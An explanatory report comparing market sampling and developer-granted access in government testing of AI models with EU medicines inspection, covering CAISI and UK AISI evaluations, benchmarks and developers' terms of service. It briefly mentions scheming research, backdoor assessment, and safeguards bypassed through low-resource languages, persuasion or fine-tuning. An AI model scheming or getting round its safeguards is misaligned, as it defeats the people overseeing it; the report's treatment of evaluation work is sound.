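# Market sampling and developer-granted access in the public testing of AI models

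## What are market sampling and developer-granted access?

Public bodies that test products either buy them on the market or ask the maker for access. A medicines inspector can buy a box of tablets from a pharmacy and send it to a laboratory without asking the manufacturer. A government tester who wants to examine a new AI model before its release asks the company for a login and runs the test if the company agrees.

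Market sampling means obtaining a product as a customer or inspector would, from wherever it is on sale or free to download, so that the maker neither chooses nor supplies the item. Developer-granted access is access to an AI model that a tester has only because the developer agreed to give it, usually under a contract or a memorandum.

AI testers use both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessment of AI relies on public information and publicly available products. They think this is insufficient and want private auditors to see much more; several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies. Market sampling is impossible before a model's release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers who have to wait for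 the commercial product can find a dangerous capability only after the public has access to it.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is a trained neural network, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Royal United Services Institute paper that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish a model from a system, which is an application built around a model, with a user interface, data connections and safety filters. The same model can be used in many systems. Someone typing into a chatbot is using a system, while someone who has downloaded the weights has only the model.

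Anyone who has a model's weights can run, inspect and modify the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. One example is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Other developers keep the weights private. Customers use these closed models through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets software send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs.

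The comparison with tablets is weaker here because a laboratory owns the tablets it buys and can crush or dissolve them as it likes, whereas a tester who pays for an account on a closed model owns no part of the model. Every answer the tester gets comes from servers that the developer controls.

Released models usually have safeguards (trained refusals, filters and monitors) that stop them from giving harmful help. When a model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer. They therefore sometimes ask for a safeguards-off version, which specialists often call "helpful-only". In this version, the developer has reduced or removed the safeguards so that testers can measure the model's full capability. Developers do not put it on general sale.

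Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a model to customers. Hurel and colleagues note that the tester then typically works on a checkpoint, a saved snapshot of a model still in development. Post-deployment testing examines models already in use, and is the only kind possible with market sampling.

### Who does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and says it has "priority access to top models". The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

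Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The new name follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Much of the writing on the centre's tests still uses CAISI.

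CAISI's remit covers both market sampling and developer-granted access. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of "adversary" countries, including for hidden backdoors, and doesn't need an invitation from the developer to do so. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026. A public tester can be independent of developers and still be close to politicians. According to a report cited in the same Reuters item, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

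Britain and the United States belong to a ten-member network that also includes the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), carries the new name. The network and its British and American member bodies have all dropped "safety" from their names.

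The private testers include METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks on a computer, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as ARC Evals, inside the Alignment Research Center, according to the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. Donors, including UK AISI, pay for most of its work. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which those companies measure the use of a model. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity.

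### Six questions about independence

People call a test independent when someone other than the maker carried it out, but that outsider may still depend on the maker for the item being tested, the time to test it and the right to speak about the results. AEF-1, a standard to which METR staff contributed, covers the "independence, access, and transparency" of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about the model, and time. Their categories mainly describe what an evaluator receives after a company agrees to give access. Comparing AI testing with medicines testing requires a longer list, because a medicines inspector's advantage begins earlier, with the choice of what to test.

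1. Who decides whether a test happens?
2. Who picks the item?
3. Is it the item the public gets?
4. How deeply can the tester look?
5. Who sets the scope and the time?
6. Who controls publication?

The two routes differ most plainly in who decides to test. Apollo Research (2026) writes that several leading companies have "voluntarily provided" some outside evaluators with access before release, so those companies chose both whether to give access and who received it. METR has tested models both ways. Of the fifteen model evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve are labelled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish weights. The partnerships are with American companies whose leading models are closed.

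Although every copy of a software file is the same, the choice of which item to test matters because a developer has many versions of a model at once, including checkpoints from different days, versions with and without safeguards, and whatever is currently running for customers. In market sampling, an inspector picks a box from the shelf, and the manufacturer does not know which. Under developer-granted access, the company supplies the version to be tested. Before release it has to, because nobody else has one.

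The version of a model that testers examine can differ from the one the public uses, sometimes through nobody's fault. A developer may continue training the model after testing ends, or may deliberately give testers a version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues list access to the production version separately from access to a low-mitigation version. The production version, with every protection in place, shows how the product behaves in the world, while a low-mitigation version lets testers measure capability without refusals getting in the way. A difference between the tested and public versions is therefore not a defect in itself, but it becomes one when a reader mistakes a result about one version for a result about the other.

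Four terms describe the depth of a tester's access. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the internal activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it runs. Outside-the-box access covers things around the model, such as training data, internal test results, logs and staff. Writers define these terms slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues allow that a black-box tester may sometimes read a model's written reasoning, while Brundage and colleagues count that reasoning as grey-box. This difference matters when comparing two testers' accounts of what they saw.

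Scope is the set of risks and behaviours the tester may examine, and time limits how much of it they can cover. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. A longer period lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that went wrong, but it takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. A tester who has downloaded a model has no access deadline and is limited only by budget.

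The parties may agree on the terms of publication in the contract, before testing begins. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Readers of a published assessment often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. This does not show that anyone does so, but the concern is hard to address without seeing the contracts.

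### Permission and depth

The depth of a tester's access to a model and the need for the developer's permission vary independently, as four common cases show.

| Case | Developer's permission | View of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight model | None needed | Deep: the tester can run, inspect and modify the weights |
| Ordinary paid account | Nothing special: the terms every customer accepts | Shallow: inputs and outputs, with safeguards on |
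| Evaluator's API account | Needed | Shallow: mostly inputs and outputs, though sometimes with safeguards off |
| Embedded evaluation | Needed, for as long as it lasts | Deep: staff, internal systems and records |

A downloaded model is the closest equivalent in AI to the box of tablets, and it is better in one respect, since the tester can copy it freely and never runs out. By publishing the weights, the developer agreed to give everyone access, so it cannot refuse a particular tester, though it can keep its next model closed.

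The two API rows look alike to the tester, who sends text and receives text in both. With the developer's consent, an evaluator's account may open earlier than a customer's, allow more queries and reach a version that no customer can buy. An ordinary account has none of these advantages, but it gives the tester the version the public gets, and the tester does not have to tell the company about the test.

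"Deep" also covers two different kinds of access in the table. Someone with downloaded weights can inspect the model's internals but may know nothing about its training data or the developer's own test results. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, may learn a great deal about the data and results without ever having access to the weights. In *Send Them In*, an opinion piece arguing for such oversight, Leicht imagines a few people from an outside organisation who sit in OpenAI's Slack and its cafeteria, read logs and ask executives for conversations. Leicht argues that many of the gravest risks arise from decisions about how to train a model, long before there is a product. Some subjects of evaluation are never sold, so market sampling can't cover them. One example is how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, which METR assessed in October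 2026.

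## How do medicines inspectors test a product without the manufacturer's consent?

Medicines inspectors in the European Union can test a product without the manufacturer's permission because the law lets them take samples. Article 111 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires each country's medicines authority to make sure that companies follow the rules. The authority inspects them, unannounced if necessary, and asks a public laboratory to test samples where appropriate. Its inspectors may visit manufacturers and wholesalers, read documents and take samples for independent testing.

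Most of these tests take place in Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs), public bodies independent of the companies whose products they test. More than 70 OMCLs in over 40 countries belong to a network coordinated by the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, according to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)*. European members recognise one another's results, so no country has to repeat a test that another has done.

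### From the list to the recall

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sponsors a yearly testing programme for centrally authorised products, which are medicines with a single marketing authorisation valid throughout the EU. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare organises the work, national inspectors collect the medicines, and official medicines control laboratories test them. EMA's *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* covers 1998 to 2017 and includes zoledronic acid, a drug given by drip for osteoporosis and for cancer that has spread to the bones. A generic version failed when the programme tested the drug in 2017.

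EMA draws up the list of products a year ahead, and its scientific committees approve it. EMA used to include each medicine three years after authorisation, but the number of authorised medicines kept growing while the resources for testing stayed about the same. It now selects medicines by risk, looking at how many patients take a medicine, how hard it is to make, how well it keeps, and what earlier inspections and tests found. Generic versions of the same drug are tested together so that the laboratories can use one protocol.

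EDQM then picks the countries where inspectors will collect the product, normally three, considering climate, sales and workload. Inspectors in each country choose the site, which should be as close to the patient as possible, preferably a community or hospital pharmacy. All the packs from one country should come from the same batch, so a typical test covers three batches. The inspector exchanges a voucher for the packs, and the manufacturer then has to replace them, according to the questions and answers in EMA's *Sampling and testing*.

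The laboratories normally have 40 working days to test a chemical medicine and 65 to test a biological one, such as an antibody. Two laboratories usually test a biological medicine because the methods are more complex and the results vary more. Official laboratories in two countries shared the work on zoledronic acid and found more of an unknown impurity than the specification, the written limits that the medicine has to meet, allowed.

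EDQM reports the results to EMA, which sends the report to the company for comment. The report also goes to the rapporteur, the expert who led the original assessment of the medicine and now advises on what to do. The zoledronic acid result led to a batch recall and a formal investigation of the defect. Breaches of good manufacturing practice were then found at the factory, where cross-contamination had affected several products. The laboratory tests had revealed a problem with one medicine, but finding the cause and the other affected medicines required access to the factory.

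### What counts as a sample

*Guidelines on the conduct of surveys of the quality of medicines* (2016), which the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote for regulators, charities and researchers, defines a sample as a product with a particular name, active ingredient, dosage form, strength, batch number and manufacturer, collected at a particular site. Tablets from the same batch bought in two pharmacies are therefore two samples. This makes sense because one pharmacy may have kept them in a cool cupboard and the other in a hot window.

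One sample also contains many tablets. WHO gives 100 as an example, enough to run the planned tests, investigate a failure and keep some back in case the manufacturer disputes the result.

Before collection begins, the organisers write a sampling plan. It lists the sites, by type and address, and the medicines to collect. It sets the minimum number of tablets or vials in each sample, the number of samples of each medicine and the total number of samples for the area. It also gives collectors detailed instructions, such as which brand to take when a shop stocks several. A good plan leaves collectors little to decide on the spot and gives sellers less chance to influence the choice.

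Medicines sampled from a pharmacy or street stall are closest to what patients take, but heat or poor storage may have spoiled them on the way. Samples from an importer's or manufacturer's warehouse show more clearly what the manufacturer supplied, and testing them may reveal a fault before the product reaches anyone.

Regulators mostly choose sites by judgement, concentrating on those where they expect problems. WHO calls this convenience sampling and considers it the best method for finding high-risk areas, but warns that the results do not generalise and that a clean result may be a false negative. Estimating how common bad medicines are requires random sampling, which needs a complete list of outlets and many more samples. Because the EU programme selects products by risk, its failure rate does not estimate the rate for all medicines on sale.

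### How much the tests find

The EU programme grew from nine products in its trial year, 1998, to 58 in 2017. EMA gives the total as more than 700, which counts some products more than once. Its yearly figures add up to 778 tests, 205 of them on products the programme had already tested.

Four of the 778 tests led to batch recalls. Besides zoledronic acid, the recalled products were a growth hormone injection that did not look as it should (2006), a veterinary antibiotic with too many impurities (2009) and a generic version of the painkiller meloxicam with the wrong acidity (2017). Lesser problems were much more common. EMA reports technical, scientific or regulatory issues with 9% of the properties tested in chemical medicines for people, and 18% of those tested in biological ones. Most needed only clarification between the company, the laboratories and the regulators, and in some cases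 the company amended its test method.

More recent results look similar. In 2023 the regular programme covered 38 medicines for people and six for animals. By the end of that year, testing of centrally authorised products, including generics, had produced one result outside the specification, according to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*. A separate scheme covers medicines that national authorities license in several countries through shared procedures. Laboratories completed about 1,300 testing projects under it in 2023, and 3.4% had at least one result outside the specification.

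The Danish OMCL checked 229 finished products in 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026). It found fault in 61.8% of its checks, mostly with the labelling, but no product failed a laboratory analysis. The agency does not publish the list of finished products it analysed, so even testing that is independent of manufacturers can leave patients unable to look up how a particular medicine did.

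So few failures may mean that the medicines are good or that the tests miss the bad ones. It is more likely that the medicines are good, because inspectors select products by risk, which should raise the number of failures. However, results from three batches are weak evidence about the quality of untested batches.

Most defects seem to reach the authorities by routes other than market sampling, including reports from manufacturers, who must disclose any they find. In 2025 EMA received 553 notifications of suspected defects in centrally authorised products and confirmed 167 of them, according to EMA's *Inspections and compliance*. Companies recalled batches of 11 products. EMA's figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 50 recalls, compared with four that came from sampling in the two decades to 2017. The comparison is rough because the periods do not overlap, but it suggests that market sampling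 is mainly a check on the other routes.

### What the manufacturer still supplies

Inspectors collect most samples for the EU programme from warehouses that belong to wholesalers or to the company that holds the marketing authorisation. EMA would prefer samples from pharmacies, but a pharmacy may not stock the product or may not have enough packs for the tests.

The company also knows that a test is coming. It signs the replacement vouchers in advance, and it provides its test methods, product specification, reference materials and reagents, according to EMA's *Sampling and testing*. It also supplies a "common test sample" of the product from a single batch, which the laboratories receive along with the packs from the market. Part of the annual fee that companies pay to keep their authorisations funds the programme.

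The laboratories need this help because their main task is to check whether a medicine complies with its authorised specification. To get a medicine authorised, the company submits a dossier describing it and the methods for controlling its quality. EDQM's *CAP Sampling & Testing Programme* explains that the test protocols come from these dossiers. A laboratory can measure an impurity on its own, but it needs an agreed limit before it can fail a batch.

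When a survey covers products from several manufacturers, WHO recommends testing them all against the same standard, where possible one from a pharmacopoeia, an official collection of tests and limits for medicines. A product that fails such a test can still be legal, because the regulator may have approved a different specification for it, so a failure is a reason for the regulator to investigate further.

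The manufacturer's methods may miss anything the manufacturer did not think to look for. The OMCLs check whether each method suits its purpose, but they do not fully validate it again and only have to show that they can carry it out properly. For generics, they can also use pharmacopoeia tests and develop their own methods, which makes them less dependent on any one company.

Some properties are hard to establish from samples. WHO notes that no laboratory can be completely certain from testing alone that a product is sterile, and that inspecting how the manufacturer makes it may be more efficient. In 2025, European authorities carried out 226 inspections of manufacturing practice at the request of EMA's committees, in addition to those in their national programmes.

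A company has good reason to cooperate, because it cannot sell a medicine without an authorisation and can lose the one it has. Under Article 116 of the directive, authorities must suspend, revoke or change the authorisation of a medicine that is harmful, does not work or differs in composition from what the company declared. They may do the same if the company has not carried out the required quality controls. Article 117 requires governments to have such a medicine withdrawn from the market, and lets them limit the withdrawal to particular batches.

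A reform of EU medicines law will soon change these rules. The European Parliament gave it final approval in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). A transition period will last until 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

Market sampling of medicines relies on compulsory authorisation, a written specification and a power to recall. Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 has the product to test, as an inspector has the tablets, but little of this regulatory support. There is no approved specification to test the model against, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

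### Official batch release

European authorities can test certain vaccines and medicines made from human blood before they go on sale. Article 114 of the directive allows a country to require the company to submit samples from every batch of these vaccines before release, and a similar rule covers blood products. An official laboratory, usually an OMCL, examines the batch and must finish within 60 days of receiving the samples. If another EU country has already examined the batch and found that it meets the specification, the company does not have to repeat the process.

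This testing is on a much larger scale than the programme for products already on the market. EDQM reports that in 2023 the laboratories evaluated about 11,900 finished batches of human vaccines and blood products, testing each one and reviewing the manufacturer's records. They also screened about 12,460 pools of blood plasma. EMA leaves these products out of its sampling programme because an official laboratory has already tested them.

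Unlike market sampling, batch release relies on samples supplied by the manufacturer, which could in principle pick out its best vials. But the manufacturer must submit samples from every batch, and it cannot sell a batch until the laboratory has finished testing it. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model without a test by UK AISI.

Regulators can also ask for tests before they authorise a medicine. Assessors request the tests when they see a need, and one of EMA's committees approves the request. The applicant then sends samples, materials and documents to the laboratory, according to EMA's *Sampling and testing of CAPs* (2025). Only the maker can supply the item, as with an unreleased AI model, but the medicines regulator can withhold permission to sell.

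### Fakes and anonymous purchases

Official laboratories also test products that the named manufacturer never made. The OMCL in Karlsruhe, Germany, examined suspect injection pens labelled as Ozempic, a diabetes medicine containing semaglutide. *Falsified Medicines in the Legal Supply Chain* reports that the pens instead contained insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin that can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar in someone who is not expecting it. Fake Ozempic pens also turned up at two British wholesalers, so they had entered the legal supply chain.

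The laboratory tested the pens because people already suspected them, so the case is little evidence of how often routine sampling would catch a fake. It does show that testing is much easier when there is something to compare the product with. Here the laboratory could compare the insulin it found in the pen with the label, which listed semaglutide. In harder cases, laboratories compare the suspect product with a genuine one, as EDQM describes.

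When a medicine is fake, the seller is the person most likely to obstruct a test. A shopkeeper who recognises an inspector may hide the bad stock. WHO therefore suggests that collectors sometimes act as mystery shoppers. They dress and speak like local customers and use a prepared story, for example that they are visiting from another part of the country and need medicine for a particular illness. Asking for 100 tablets can give them away, because few customers buy that many. WHO also warns against returning repeatedly to the same shops, since the owners may realise that someone is sampling their stock and change their behaviour.

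In the EU, Regulation (EU) 2017/625 governs official checks on food, animal feed and related goods. Under Article 36, inspectors may order goods sold at a distance, such as through a website, without identifying themselves, and use what arrives as an official sample. The seller therefore has no reason to send them anything better than it sends other customers. Once the goods arrive, the authority must tell the seller that they are part of an official control. If it has them tested, it must also make sure that the seller can exercise its right to a second expert opinion.

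This rule comes closer than any other medicine or food rule to testing an online AI service through an ordinary account. But the food inspector receives a parcel and can keep part of it for the second expert, while the AI tester has only a record of the answers. If the developer has since changed the model, it may be impossible to repeat the test.

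## Can a public tester simply download or buy an AI model?

A public tester can download an open-weight model and test it without telling the developer. The tester can also easily open an account to use a closed model, but must accept terms that prohibit some of the tests a safety tester would most want to run, and the developer can close the account.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on cloud-based Nvidia chips and did not need the company's servers.

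Testers who run a model themselves can make setup mistakes that may lower its scores, and the developer can then blame the tester. CAISI therefore used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and the maximum amount of reasoning. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

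CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the nine beforehand, so it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. Two of the nine were not public. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, although a few outsiders may have seen them.

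Secret questions are useful because a developer may have trained its model on the published ones, by accident or on purpose. Laboratories that test medicines do not have this problem, because a tablet cannot be trained on a test.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
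| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

In DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

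CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches certainty as ability grows. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and reported ability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

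The eight-month figure depends on choices that another tester could reasonably make differently. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. That rule, applied to the nine benchmarks, would give half the total weight to the three on which DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind GPT-5.5, because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each while mathematics has three. Fixing the list in advance stops testers from choosing benchmarks by their results, but the list may still be a poor sample of what people use models for. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them.

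The GPQA-Diamond check is good evidence that the model answered questions properly on CAISI's chips, but it has limits too. Some of the largest gaps were on tasks where the model worked through many steps as an agent, with a standard agent program and a fixed token budget. CAISI controlled both to make the comparison fair, but a model that works best with its developer's own tools may lose more from this than its rivals do. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such differences.

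The results of the two secret tests are also not enough to conclude that DeepSeek trained its model on the public tests. DeepSeek V4 did just as badly on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI drew from an existing Arizona State University platform, so at least part of the gap probably reflects weaker skills.

CAISI is an American government body comparing a Chinese model with American ones, so readers may want someone else to repeat its work. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests on public benchmarks without asking CAISI or DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench while its tasks are secret. CAISI said it would publish a description of PortBench and a fuller account of its method.

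Testers who download a model also decide what to test for. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and measured censorship as well as ability. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, and with 7% when it asked in English. A Chinese developer whose approval was required would have had little reason to agree to the censorship test.

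### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI also tested DeepSeek V4, and in July 2026 it published a comparison of open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability. AISI ran the open models without using the developers' own services, so it too did not depend on the developers.

UK AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 about as well as one released five months before it. UK AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

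UK AISI concludes that open models are four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4. On the simulated attack, DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

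Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models since January 2026. This is half CAISI's figure, but CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, whether open or closed, and used different tests.

People also define the gap in different ways. UK AISI looks for the older closed model that a new open model most resembles. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching the same score. By that measure, a gap can be about ten months even if the open model that closes it is less than ten months behind the best closed models of its day. The "eight months behind" figure for DeepSeek V4 therefore depends on how the gap is defined, unlike a tablet's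 impurity level.

### Kimi K3, before the weights came out

A developer may offer an open-weight model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In testing, Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the test's most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with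 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

The institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3, and said this was because of its "hosting setup". They therefore had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

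UK AISI and CAISI do not explain the hosting setup or how they got access to it. They may have bought an ordinary account, or Moonshot may have made an arrangement with them and chosen which version they saw. Whoever runs the servers can usually read what testers send, including questions from private benchmarks, so testers have a reason to hold some tests back.

The American closed models in the comparison had their system-level safeguards switched off, so the assessment needed help from their developers, even if it needed none from Moonshot.

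Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Testers could then run the model on their own hardware, and UK AISI had already announced plans to test it once the weights were out. Developers never publish the weights of the most capable closed models, so testers have to use the developer's service or somebody else's licensed copy of it.

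### Testing through a paid account

Outside researchers have found a lot through ordinary accounts, but their findings apply to other customers only if the company gives testers the same model as everyone else. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that researchers found in released models. Some safeguards failed when a request was in a less widely used language, and others failed when the request used persuasion. Researchers also removed safeguards through the developers' own fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further on their own examples.

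Price is a small obstacle for a government. AISI estimates that one full-length run of The Last Ones costs about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850. The same run would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. These differences may matter more to a university researcher who wants to repeat many such tests on several models.

The contract is a greater obstacle. Safety testers often want to know whether a determined user can get past a model's safeguards, and they can only find out by trying. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or get around rate limits, which cap use of a service in a given time. They also forbid extracting output automatically, so a tester may not use a program to put thousands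 of benchmark questions to ChatGPT. The API is meant for automated use, but a 2025 copy of OpenAI's agreement for its business services contains the same ban on bypassing safety measures. People in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have a separate version of the consumer terms.

As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Jailbreaking means tricking a model into giving answers its safeguards should block. Testers who ask for authorization are no longer doing market sampling, because they have told the developer about the test and given it the chance to refuse.

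Other companies have similar rules, although they are often vaguer. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited some form of "platform abuse", which often included breaching guardrails. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive. Google's were hard to assemble because its rules for AI are spread over several documents. Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers have to guess how a company would interpret a vague clause, and that the clause may change during the research. Disputes with DeepSeek go to Hangzhou and disputes with xAI to Texas, which would probably worry a small research group based elsewhere.

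The terms also make it hard for testers to use a cover story, as mystery shoppers do when they buy medicines. OpenAI requires accurate information at registration. Anthropic forbids customers from opening several accounts to avoid detection, or returning under another account after a ban. A tester can still behave like an ordinary customer and ask ordinary questions, but may run into trouble when the questions resemble an attacker's.

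### What happens to researchers who break the terms

A company that suspects a breach can close the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended people most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product reproduced copyrighted images. The subscriptions were not refundable, so the lost fees could quickly reach hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was difficult because the bans also covered credit cards and email addresses.

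Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, a company can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for unauthorized use of a computer, or under copyright law for bypassing technical protections. How these laws apply to someone who prompts a model to misbehave is not settled. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already accused the New York Times of hacking, over research the newspaper did for its copyright case against the company. Midjourney warned in its terms that "we're going to come find You" if someone's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money.

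This evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from informal discussions among researchers who had chosen to do safety work, and they withheld most details to protect anonymity. They also report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The effect on research may still be large, because people who depend on an account for all their work have reason not to risk it. Some researchers said they chose to study milder attacks, or shared their findings only with close contacts.

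Nobody can suspend the account of a tester who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. But downloading a model usually means accepting a licence. Llama 2's licence ended the user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Meta could then object to further use, although it could not delete the file from the tester's computer.

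### Applying for better access

Developers have set up several schemes, for different purposes, that let people do more than an ordinary account allows. Most are open only to applicants the company approves.

Anthropic's most elaborate scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, is for people who use Claude to test the security of other software. In October 2026 it had three tiers, each with looser cybersecurity safeguards than the one below. Individuals can join only the lowest tier. They must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A government red team, a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses, can apply for the middle tier. It must give its name, size and leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance, and show evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for the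 highest tier together with the US government.

The scheme is of limited use to someone who wants to test Claude itself. Members must still follow the entire usage policy, including the ban on jailbreaking without permission. Anthropic normally keeps their data to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

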